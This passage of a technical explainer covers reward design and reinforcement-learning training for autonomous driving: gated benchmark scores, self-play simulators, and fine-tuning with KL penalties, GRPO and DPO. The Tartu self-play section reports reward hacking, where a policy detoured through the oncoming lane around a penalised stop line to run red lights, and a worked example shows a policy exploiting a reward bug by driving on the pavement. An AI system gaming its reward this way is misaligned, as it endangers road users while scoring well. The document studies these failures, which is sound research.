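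Rare events also make the multipliers unreliable. If the probability of a crash is 0.0001 per pass, 100,000 simulated passes contain about ten crashes. A smaller batch may contain none, so the multiplier falls even though the policy is no safer.

Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits. If an engineer requires zero line breaches and an average progress of at least 0.5, a car stuck behind a van that never moves cannot satisfy both, and the multipliers keep growing. A rulebook avoids this problem because there are always one or more least bad options under it, even when every outcome is terrible.

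### Multiplying by pass-or-fail gates

A gated score multiplies a weighted average by factors that fall to zero after a serious failure. The best-known example in this field is the PDMS, short for Predictive Driver Model Score, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced with the driving benchmark of the same name:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The policy plans four seconds of driving from real sensor recordings. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

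| Part | What it measures | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely make | From 0 to 1 |
| TTC | Keeping the time to collision above a threshold | 0 or 1 |
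| C | Keeping acceleration and jerk within limits | 0 or 1 |

A car that stands still safely and smoothly passes both gates. It gets full marks for time to collision and comfort but none for progress, so its score is (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.58. A car that makes full progress but at some point comes too close to hitting another vehicle gets the same score, because progress and time to collision have equal weight.

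A score of 0.58 is poor compared with the recorded human drivers' average of 0.95, although that average is inflated because the benchmark leaves out scenes where the human scored below 0.8. But 0.58 is far above the 0.22 that a car averages in the same scenes by keeping a constant speed and direction.

In the van scene, suppose passing earns full marks unless the car crashes, which brings the score to 0. The expected score is then 0.9999, compared with 0.58 for waiting, so the car passes. It would still pass at a much higher risk, since passing has the higher expected score as long as

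1 − p > 7/12

or p < 5/12, about 42%. The gate looks strict, but a crash can cost no more than the score for one scene. Once the result is uncertain and training maximises the average, the car trades that loss against progress at a fixed rate, much as it would with a weighted sum.

The PDMS has no term for solid lines, so crossing one does not lower the score. If an engineer made the line a gate, passing the van would always score 0, and the car would wait for as long as the van stood there.

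The benchmark might not reward passing the van, because a car that waits might lose no points for progress. The benchmark disregards low progress if the reference planner could not have advanced at least 5 m. That planner cannot change lanes, as Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Driving is a Game*, so it would probably get stuck behind the van too.

The benchmark's second version uses an extended score, the EPDMS. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it as

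EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

The new gates are for driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TL). LK is lane keeping, and EC is extended comfort, which depends on how well successive plans agree. This version penalises more kinds of bad driving, but it also gives a stationary car more points. If the car passes everything except progress, it scores 11/16, or about 0.69.

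Gates also remove distinctions between bad outcomes. Hitting a pedestrian at 2 m/s and at 10 m/s both score 0, so once a collision is unavoidable, braking does not improve the score. A rulebook with a rule that measures impact energy would still rank braking higher.

Published averages of the separate parts can be misleading as well, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting them into the formula. Suppose a car scores full marks in one scene but leaves the road and hits someone in another. Its average PDMS is 0.5, but its NC and DAC also average 0.5 each, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25.

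### Changing weights and removing terms

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, tested what happens when a reward leaves out whole goals. Their policy, ZTRS, learns from rewards without copying what a human did in each scene. It chooses among 16,384 four-second trajectories that the researchers derived from a large set of recorded driving. They can calculate the reward for every trajectory in advance, so training compares all of them and doesn't have to find good ones by chance.

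They grouped the parts of the EPDMS into safety, progress and comfort, and trained the policy with one, two or all three groups. All the results are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reward | EPDMS | Progress | Smoothness | Agreement between successive plans | Avoiding collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 72.0 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 98.6 |
| Safety and progress | 82.4 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 98.4 |
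| Safety, progress and comfort | 85.3 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 97.8 |

Part of the gain is automatic, because the EPDMS counts progress and comfort. Progress has 5/16 of the weight and rose by 20.5 points when the researchers added it to the reward, which accounts for roughly 6 of the 10 points gained at that step. Smoothness also improved, before the reward included a comfort term, so the progress and comfort goals supported each other. The collision-avoidance score fell slightly as the researchers added goals. This could be chance, but a rising total can hide such a trade-off.

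The policy trained on safety alone still made progress, unlike the cars in CARLA that were trained only with penalties and hardly moved. The short scenes probably helped, because a car that is already moving covers some distance in four seconds whatever it does. ZTRS also uses separate predictions of the driving measures when it makes its final choice, so the reward was not the only influence on that choice.

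Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, changed the strength of a term instead. They work at a research institute of the Chinese carmaker Chery. Their policy first imitates human driving, and reinforcement learning then trains two added networks that correct its planned positions and headings. For part of this training they added a progress bonus to the PDMS:

bonus = λ × EP × (2 − EP)

In this formula, λ is the strength of the bonus, which the researchers chose and kept fixed. A plan earns the bonus only if it gets full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. With no bonus, the finished policy scored 88.74 out of 100. Setting λ to 0.5 raised the score by 0.01 and setting it to 1 raised it by 0.10, but setting it to 2 lowered it by 0.02.

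These differences are too small to show that a strength of 1 is best. The researchers trained with fixed random seeds and gave no margins of error for this comparison. The margins they gave for complete systems elsewhere in the paper were several times larger than 0.1. The bonus rewards progress, but it also penalises discomfort and close calls. For example, at an EP of 0.84 and a strength of 1, a plan that fails the comfort test loses about 0.97 of bonus as well as the usual 2/12.

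Ma and colleagues also tried an extra penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The average safety cost rose from 0.0567 to 0.0575 when they applied the penalty to the position network and to 0.0585 when they applied it to the heading network. One likely reason the penalty did not help is that the gates already scored plans that crashed or left the road at or near zero. Training also compares several plans for the same scene and rescales the differences between their rewards, which removes some of the effect of a larger penalty.

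Distelzweig and colleagues built a planner that uses its reward only to rank 128 candidate plans for the car, not to train a driving policy. The reward combines distance from other vehicles, progress and comfort. A trained network predicts how other road users will move. The planner starts from these predictions and repeatedly adjusts the likelihood of each road user's options in response to what the others may do.

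On a set of difficult simulated scenes, changing the weights affected the score only slightly. Removing a term lowered it noticeably, and removing the progress term lowered it most. In lane-change scenes with more interaction between vehicles, removing the collision terms hurt the score more than it had in the first set. The researchers kept the weights within what they call reasonable ratios and never gave comfort more weight than progress, so their result doesn't show that any set of weights would work.

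### Why the weights sometimes seem not to matter

A planner that ranks fixed candidates chooses correctly as long as the right one comes first. In the van scene, any line weight from 0 to just below 0.9 gives the same decision. Distelzweig and colleagues' candidates also stay on the road and within the speed limit by design, so no choice of weights can select a plan that breaks these rules. Removing a term sets its weight to zero, which is a much bigger change because it may leave nothing to separate a good plan from a useless one.

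Training gives a reward more ways to affect behaviour. The reward changes which actions the policy tries, and over a long drive it can encourage the car to wait at a green light, as the Roach reward did. Jaeger and colleagues changed the whole form of that reward. *CARE-Drive* changed one term, started from a policy that could already drive, scored single four-second plans, and penalised moving far from the starting policy during training. These differences probably made the weights matter less in *CARE-Drive*.

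The effect of a weight may also not be clear from the total score. In another ZTRS experiment, Li and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the reward whenever a plan disagreed too much with the one before. Agreement between plans rose from 53.8 to 77.2 and progress fell from 89.3 to 84.1, but the total rose only from 84.2 to 85.3. A passenger would probably notice the change more than the total suggests. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places when all the weights were equal, but those systems had already been trained. Training them with equal weights might have produced different driving.

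Rare scenes in which goals conflict also have little effect on average scores. Suppose one test scene in 1,000 contains a double-parked van, and a small change in the line weight makes the car wait instead of pass. If its PDMS in that scene falls from 1 to 0.58, the average falls by about 0.0004, or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 100. *CARE-Drive*'s best bonus had an effect more than twice as large, and even that was too small to distinguish from chance. Engineers who want to know what a weight does therefore have to test it in scenes where the goals conflict.

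## Training by trial and error in simulation

A policy that learns from rewards has to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing, so nearly all of this training happens in simulators. Whoever builds the simulator decides how other drivers react and how long a red light lasts. These decisions can affect what the policy learns as much as the reward does.

### One round of training

Training repeats a cycle of four steps:

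1. **Act.** The policy gives each available action, such as braking or holding speed, a probability. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the car sometimes tries something unusual.
2. **Simulate.** The simulator moves the car and everyone else forward by a fraction of a second and checks for collisions.
3. **Score.** The reward function gives the step a number. The first three steps repeat until there is a large batch of them.
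4. **Update.** The training algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and actions that turned out worse less likely. The next batch comes from the new policy.

The usual algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. A second network, the critic, estimates the return that the car can expect from each situation. The advantage A of an action is the return that followed it minus the critic's estimate. PPO then maximises the average of

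min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose a car stuck behind the double-parked van passes it with a probability of 0.1. On one attempt it passes and gets a return of 1.0. The critic expected 0.4, so the advantage A is 0.6. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability to 0.12 lifts the objective from 0.6 to 0.72, and raising it further adds nothing, so one lucky pass can't make a car that usually waits start passing every time. Reaching a probability of 0.5 takes about nine such rounds, each with fresh attempts. If an oncoming car appears in enough of those attempts, the advantage becomes negative and the probability falls.

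### Who else is on the road

The simplest way to fill a simulated street is to replay recorded traffic. But if the trained car slows down where the recorded driver did not, the replayed vehicle behind may hit it, and the policy may learn that slowing down is dangerous.

Rule-based traffic reacts. The most common version is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration to

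a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the target gap. Suppose a car with a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² is travelling at 10 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s and a target gap of 12 m. It speeds up at about 0.8 m/s² if the actual gap is 24 m, and slows at about 0.3 m/s² if the gap is 12 m. Such cars drive courteously and predictably, so they provide poor practice for merges where drivers compete for the same space.

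In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles, so the traffic improves along with the policy.

Simulators also differ in what the car observes. Abstract ones give it the positions and speeds of nearby objects as numbers, which is fast but bypasses the cameras. Photorealistic ones draw images. *RAD* (2025) used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as a huge number of small coloured blobs, so a computer can draw the street from viewpoints the camera never had. The policy learned first by imitation, then by imitation and reinforcement learning together. In reconstructed streets that it had not trained on, it collided about a third as often as policies that learned only by imitation. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, though, so the result is little evidence of how the car would negotiate with drivers who respond to it.

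### GIGAFLOW and its many kinds of driver

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple took self-play much further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their abstract simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. A single small network controls every road user, from pedestrians to trucks. For each one, the network is given the destinations it must reach and the positions and speeds of its neighbours, but not where those neighbours are going. The training used no recordings of human driving.

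These are the main terms of the reward, where w is a weight:

| Event | Points | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Fixed |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a limit on acceleration or jerk | −w at every step | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller terms encourage the car to keep moving, stay near the middle of its lane, face the right way and avoid reversing.

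In a method called reward conditioning, the software randomly draws new reward weights for every road user at the start of each episode and gives them to the policy as an input. A driver with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for hitting something at 10 m/s, which it can earn back at the next waypoint, while a driver with a weight of 3 loses 4 points. The first has reason to force its way into gaps that the second should refuse, and the same network learns both ways of driving. Drivers can't see each other's weights, so each also has to cope with others nearby who may be reckless.

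After training, engineers choose one fixed set of weights. For their longest test, the team set the weights for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights to the top of their ranges, and the comfort weight to the middle. This made the car drive carefully without any retraining. Lowering the red-light weight makes the same network more likely to run red lights. Reward conditioning therefore lets engineers decide part of the goal after they have seen the car drive. It probably works only within the trained ranges, since the network was never trained on weights outside them, such as a collision weight of 10.

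The team set some of the goals outside the reward. The discount factor was 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a ten-second wait lowers the value of a destination by about 0.03 points and a one-minute wait lowers it by about 0.18. Ignoring crash risk, a driver with a red-light weight of 0.1 should wait ten seconds but run the light rather than wait a minute. The team therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. In tests, the policy also waited at much longer lights. The researchers attributed this to the policy being reactive, meaning that it responds to the present scene and doesn't track how long it has been waiting.

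The researchers also made some of the simulated drivers worse on purpose. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard for no reason. The policy learned to drive among them, but the software left these drivers' actions out of the training data.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on eight graphics processors. Most of the driving was uneventful, and the critic had predicted it well. The software discarded about 80% of the steps because their advantage was close to zero, which more than doubled the training speed. In a test where several lanes narrowed to one, vehicles left their lanes and crashed after 100 million steps. After a billion steps they mostly avoided collisions, but those in the far lanes could not merge. After 100 billion steps all merged reliably, although the reward has no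 term for merging.

### How good GIGAFLOW's drivers are

The team tested one policy in three simulators, including Waymax, which Waymo built around its own recordings. Scores are out of 100:

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a set of long routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

GIGAFLOW's policy had not trained in any of these simulators, while the earlier systems had been built for the ones they were tested in. But its training maps were distorted copies of CARLA's, so only the streets in Waymax and nuPlan were really new to it. The team devised its own formula for the Waymax score, although the collision rates behind it also differ widely, at 0.43% for GIGAFLOW and 4.59% for an imitation-trained policy. The nuPlan result is the least informative because, as Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Self-Play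 and Scale*, a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions already scores about 92 there.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also used a benchmark from Waymo to measure how closely the driving resembled that of people. Their policy scored 0.62, the best imitation-trained model in the comparison scored 0.66, and recorded human driving scored 0.72. These differences are larger than they look, because a simulation in which every road user stands still scores 0.50.

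The policy drove more than 3 million km on average before it hit something or left the road, over three times the average distance Americans drive per police-recorded crash. However, every vehicle in this test was a copy of the same policy with the same careful weights. The team had removed the random errors in how vehicles moved, and each copy perceived the other vehicles as slightly larger than they were. All vehicles were between 2 and 5.5 metres long, so there were no pedestrians or buses. The result shows that careful copies of one policy rarely crash when they can observe their world accurately, but not how often the policy would crash among people.

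### From numbers to camera images

A policy that takes in exact positions can't drive from a camera. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with Gigapixel, a simulator that draws very plain pictures. Vehicles are boxes, lane markings are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. Gigapixel can draw about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator based on Gaussian splatting.

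The researchers first trained a teacher with PPO on exact positions, drawing reward weights at random for each vehicle as in GIGAFLOW. A larger network, the student, then learned from the plain pictures by a version of DAgger. The student drove every vehicle in the scene, and the teacher supplied the trajectory it would have followed from each situation. In a comparison using a small network, this method reached a good driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than learning from rewards directly.

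The student also received the weights the teacher was using, because a cautious teacher and an aggressive one produce different outputs for the same picture. Anyone using such a policy has to choose fixed values for these weights, for instance ones that describe a careful driver.

Finally, the team paired real photographs with plain drawings of the same scenes. They adjusted the part of the network that processes images until it gave similar results for both, and left the driving behaviour learned in the simulator unchanged.

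In HUGSIM, the finished self-play policy scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. In a simpler version that proposes only one trajectory, self-play scored 33.2 and imitation 20.7. In the most extreme scenes, however, the imitation-trained policy scored higher, by 32.5 to 21.6. It tended to drive fast and outran the aggressive drivers around it, while the self-play policy gave way to them and often got stuck. Over all the tests, the imitation-trained car hit things at an average speed of 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play car.

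It is less clear how much of the benefit came from self-play itself. The student scored 18.6 with plain imitation and 30.1 when it practised controlling one car among traffic that did not learn. Practising in a closed loop therefore accounts for 11.5 points of the gain, and self-play for another 3.1. In the second-hardest group of scenes, the version without self-play scored slightly higher. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage from self-play.

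### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build something like GIGAFLOW for a real city. The researchers work at the University of Tartu in Estonia and hope eventually to run the policy in a car there, so they trained it on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Their reward closely follows GIGAFLOW's. They also varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration, without including this information in the policy's inputs. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently.

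Their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the team treated the line at every such sign as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing it. GIGAFLOW may not have penalised this either. The paper's main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the formulas in its appendix penalise only running red lights.

Sisask and colleagues could therefore observe which rules a policy would follow without being rewarded for it. They built test scenes on the Tartu map and watched the better of their two policies drive through them.

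| Rule | Scenes | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | 128 | Turned from the wrong lane once; changed lanes only 1 to 3 seconds before most left turns |
| Give way when joining a main road | 63 | No collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Give way to a pedestrian already crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71%, drove in front in 15% |

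The policy followed a rule when breaking it would have lowered its reward for some other reason. Turning from the wrong lane makes it harder to reach the next waypoint, and driving into a pedestrian counts as a collision. The reward does not favour the driver on the main road, and when the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 scenes.

The same pattern appeared at stop signs in CARLA, which does count failing to stop as an offence. The researchers watched recordings of 117 such violations. In 62% of them, the car drove through a junction with no other vehicle, or none it had to deal with. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the other 14%, it should have stopped and did not, which created a dangerous situation. The collision penalty encouraged the policy to stop when somebody was coming, but nothing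 encouraged it to stop at an empty junction. According to Tesla, most human drivers treat stop signs similarly.

Sisask and colleagues also reviewed 110 red-light violations. About 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, the car lost points if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

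The other 16%, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The penalised line stretched only across the lane entering the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and continued through the red light without losing any points. Because the car never touched the line, a larger penalty would only have made the detour more attractive compared with crossing it. The team suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

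GIGAFLOW's policy hardly ever ran red lights in CARLA, although its reward for them is, as far as the Tartu team can tell, very similar. So the loophole alone doesn't determine whether a policy will find and use it. The gap in overall results is also large:

| Test | Tartu | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, the long routes | 23 | 92 |
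| Waymax score | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax collision rate | 2.20% | 0.43% |

In CARLA, the Tartu policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's did. It lost points mostly by ignoring stop signs and red lights, taking wrong turns and getting stuck. The Tartu network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, had 57 years of simulated practice instead of 9,500, and had never trained on CARLA's maps. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

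The Tartu study also tested whether reward conditioning makes drivers behave differently. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, compared with the roughly 19% expected if the weight made no difference. But the weight for leaving the road affected behaviour only at the bottom of its range, and drivers with weights of 0.3 and 1 avoided the edge equally well.

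### Good company and bad company

In self-play, copies of one policy can converge on rules that nobody else follows. Suppose two cars approach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road. They never crash as long as the same road always has priority, whichever road that is. Both rules earn the same reward, so self-play can settle on giving priority to the side road. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and a side-road car running the policy would have to detect in time that the human's car is not slowing down.

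The Tartu scenes are fairly close to this. The side-road car went first in 59% of them and there were no crashes, because the policy was driving both cars.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play and tested them in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, a problem that testing only in self-play would not have revealed. That higher rate didn't fall steadily with more training, even after 100 billion steps. The gap was even wider for a richer reward with terms for comfort and lane keeping.

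The policy was still useful in unfamiliar traffic. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, reaching the goal and smooth driving, the simple-reward policy compared with a rule-based planner as follows:

| Other traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| IDM cars | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Replayed recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 |

Both planners did worst among replayed vehicles, which can't react to anyone, so overfitting explains only part of the policy's decline. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes of mostly routine driving, the rule-based planner did better than the policy among both IDM cars and replayed traffic.

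GIGAFLOW's policy handled IDM cars well in nuPlan and Waymax, so self-play doesn't have to cause this kind of overfitting. Its training included drivers with very different weights and some who behaved erratically, and it ran for ten times as many steps. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that reward conditioning can narrow the gap, but note that choosing the ranges from which the weights are drawn is itself a design problem for engineers.

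They also trained a policy with reward conditioning and set it to be aggressive, normal or cautious. Among IDM cars, the aggressive setting collided most often, as expected. The cautious setting collided slightly more often than the normal one, probably because hesitating in dense traffic causes conflicts. The most cautious setting is therefore not always the safest, and engineers have to test the setting they choose among cars that drive differently.

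### Adding some human driving

Human recordings can show a policy which rules people actually follow. One method adds a penalty for differing from human drivers, so that training maximises

J(π) − β · D(π, h)

where J is the average return, h is a model of human driving, β is the strength of the penalty and D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the human ones. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π · ln(π/h) over the available actions.

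Suppose human drivers on a side road give way 95% of the time. A policy that gives way 41% of the time has a divergence of about 1.1, and one that gives way 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02. With β = 0.1, the first loses 0.11 points and the second loses 0.002. The difference is small next to the penalty for a crash, but it is enough to favour the human rule because both rules earn the same reward when a policy drives among copies of itself.

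*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving that has learned from recordings to predict people's next movements. During self-play, this model supplies an extra reward when the policy drives like a person. According to the paper, this is the first self-play method to compete with the best imitation-trained policies while remaining scalable.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how little human driving is enough. Their results among IDM cars, with scores from 0 to 1, include the following:

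| Maps used for self-play | Human driving added | Score | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.30 | 42.8% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 0.43 | 33.1% |
| 10 | 3 hours | 0.37 | 37.3% |
| 100 | None | 0.58 | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.66 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 0.63 | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.84 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | None | 0.88 | 3.2% |

With 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data cut collisions by about two-fifths. Adding three hours helped less than adding half an hour, and the difference exceeded the margins of error with both 10 and 100 maps. But going from 100 maps to 1,000, without any human driving data, cut collisions by four-fifths. Some collisions that seem to result from unfamiliar drivers may therefore result from unfamiliar streets, a problem engineers can fix with more maps.

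Training on more maps would not necessarily teach a policy who goes first at a junction, since copies of the policy can all learn the same wrong rule in any number of cities. Tests with IDM cars are also poor at revealing this mistake, because those cars don't model human expectations about priority. The Tartu team has not found a general formula for whether a car gave way properly, and suggests learning such behaviour from recordings of human driving.

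## Refining an imitation-trained policy with rewards and human judgements

Most developers of end-to-end systems first train a policy by imitation, then train it further with a reward. Self-play starts with an untrained policy, though it sometimes adds a little human driving data.

Training a policy by imitation first makes learning from rewards faster. An untrained policy crashes at the first bend, so for a long time it learns little from the reward beyond how to stay on the road. A policy that can already drive reaches merges and blocked lanes, where it can learn more from the reward. Recordings of human driving also contain much that nobody has written into a reward, such as how early to slow down for a pedestrian who might step out.

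Training on a reward can erase such habits if they earn no reward, because only the penalty for deviating from the original policy preserves them.

### How far the policy may drift

In the general form that Yang and colleagues give, training maximises

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the imitation-trained one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the car chooses from a fixed list of options, the best policy gives each option y a probability proportional to

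π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)

where R(y) is the option's reward.

Suppose an imitation-trained policy behind the double-parked van waits 90% of the time and passes 10% of the time. Waiting earns 0.4 points and passing earns 1. About once in a million times, the policy would drive along the pavement, which earns 2 points because of a mistake in the reward.

| λ | Waits | Passes | Drives on the pavement |
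|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 5 in a million |
| 0.2 | 30.9% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 80.5% | 17.7% |

With a strong penalty, the policy hardly changes, while with a weak one it learns to pass the van but also to exploit the mistake in the reward. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* justifies its own penalty as a way to stop the policy from over-optimising a noisy or biased reward.

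The penalty also preserves bad habits. If Tesla's figure is right and only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs, a policy that copies them rolls through 199 times for every full stop. If the reward for a full stop is 1 point higher than for a roll, λ must be below about 0.19 for the car to stop more often than it rolls.

### Waymo's early test

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation and reward on a large amount of real driving. They had more than 100,000 miles of recordings from San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their objective adds an imitation term to the reward:

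average return + λ · average of ln π(a|s) over the recordings

where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded driver's action a in situation s. This ties the policy to the recordings instead of to a frozen copy of itself. In situations unlike any recording, the imitation term has little influence and the reward does most of the teaching.

The reward covered only safety. It was zero as long as the car kept at least 1 m from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it fell below zero as the car came closer. The team trained four kinds of policy on the hardest 10% of scenes, identified with a network that predicted where an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash. The team counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

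| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, open-loop | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation, closed-loop | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination of imitation and rewards had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over that method and drove less far. The reward-only policy swerved more and accelerated more abruptly than human drivers.

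Some of the failures occurred because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy. In 15 of them, a replayed vehicle ran into the car, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. In another 7, the car had strayed into the wrong lane or merged badly. None of the imitation policy's 40 failures were of this kind, and the reward had no term for traffic law. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car noticeably less safe.

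### Scoring trajectories against each other

Many refinement projects do without PPO's critic and use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in 2024 for language models. The policy generates several trajectories for the same scene, and the advantage of each depends on how it compares with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

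Suppose four trajectories score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.0, and the last scores 0.0 because it ends in a crash. The average is 0.575 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are about +0.9, +0.9, −0.2 and −1.6. Training makes the two good trajectories more likely, the mediocre one slightly less likely and the crash much less likely.

An engineer who wants the car to avoid crashes more strongly might lower the crash score from 0 to −1. The crash's advantage then falls only from −1.6 to −1.7, because the standard deviation of the scores also grows. The mediocre trajectory's advantage changes more, rising from −0.2 to +0.2, so training now encourages that trajectory.

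The division also inflates trivial differences. In a group that scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the last trajectory gets −1.7, as low as a crash would get. *Alpamayo-R1* subtracts the average but doesn't divide, so that trajectory would get −0.0075.

If all four trajectories score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. Yang and colleagues say this is especially common in driving, because routine scenes are easy and imitation-trained policies stay close to what the recorded drivers did. In the scene with the van, for example, all the plans might be slightly different ways of waiting. For reward training, NVIDIA therefore selected scenes in which the policy's probabilities did not match the rewards, and mixed in a similar number of random scenes.

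### Learning from pairs

Sometimes it is easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to give either a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023 and also developed for language models, trains on such pairs. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected one l, the loss is

−ln σ( β · [ ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant that engineers choose.

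Suppose a car is passing a cyclist. The preferred trajectory, w, leaves the cyclist 1.6 m of clearance and the rejected one, l, leaves 0.8 m. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Training then changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.2. This makes w 1.5 times as likely as before and l half as likely, so the ratio of w's probability to l's triples. With β = 1, the loss falls to −ln 0.75, or 0.29.

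With β = 0.1, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to reach the same loss. A small β therefore lets the policy drift far, as a small λ does.

Because the loss depends only on the ratio, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.067 also give a loss of 0.29, although the good trajectory is now half as likely as before. The rest of the probability has gone to trajectories that nobody compared. CSN, a driving method in the survey by Yang and colleagues, adds an imitation-style term to the preference loss, which should help prevent this problem.

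The trained policy depends heavily on which pairs of trajectories the engineers choose. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes a system that samples trajectories from the policy and looks for ones that resemble the human's but are unsafe. Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked car with 20 cm to spare. A plan 30 cm closer to the parked car would hit it, while a plan 50 cm further away would be safe. The imitation loss is lower for the crash, because it is closer to the recording. *DriveDPO* uses the human-like crash as the rejected trajectory and pairs it with one that is both safe and reasonably human-like. According to the paper, this made the policy significantly safer than choosing pairs naively did.

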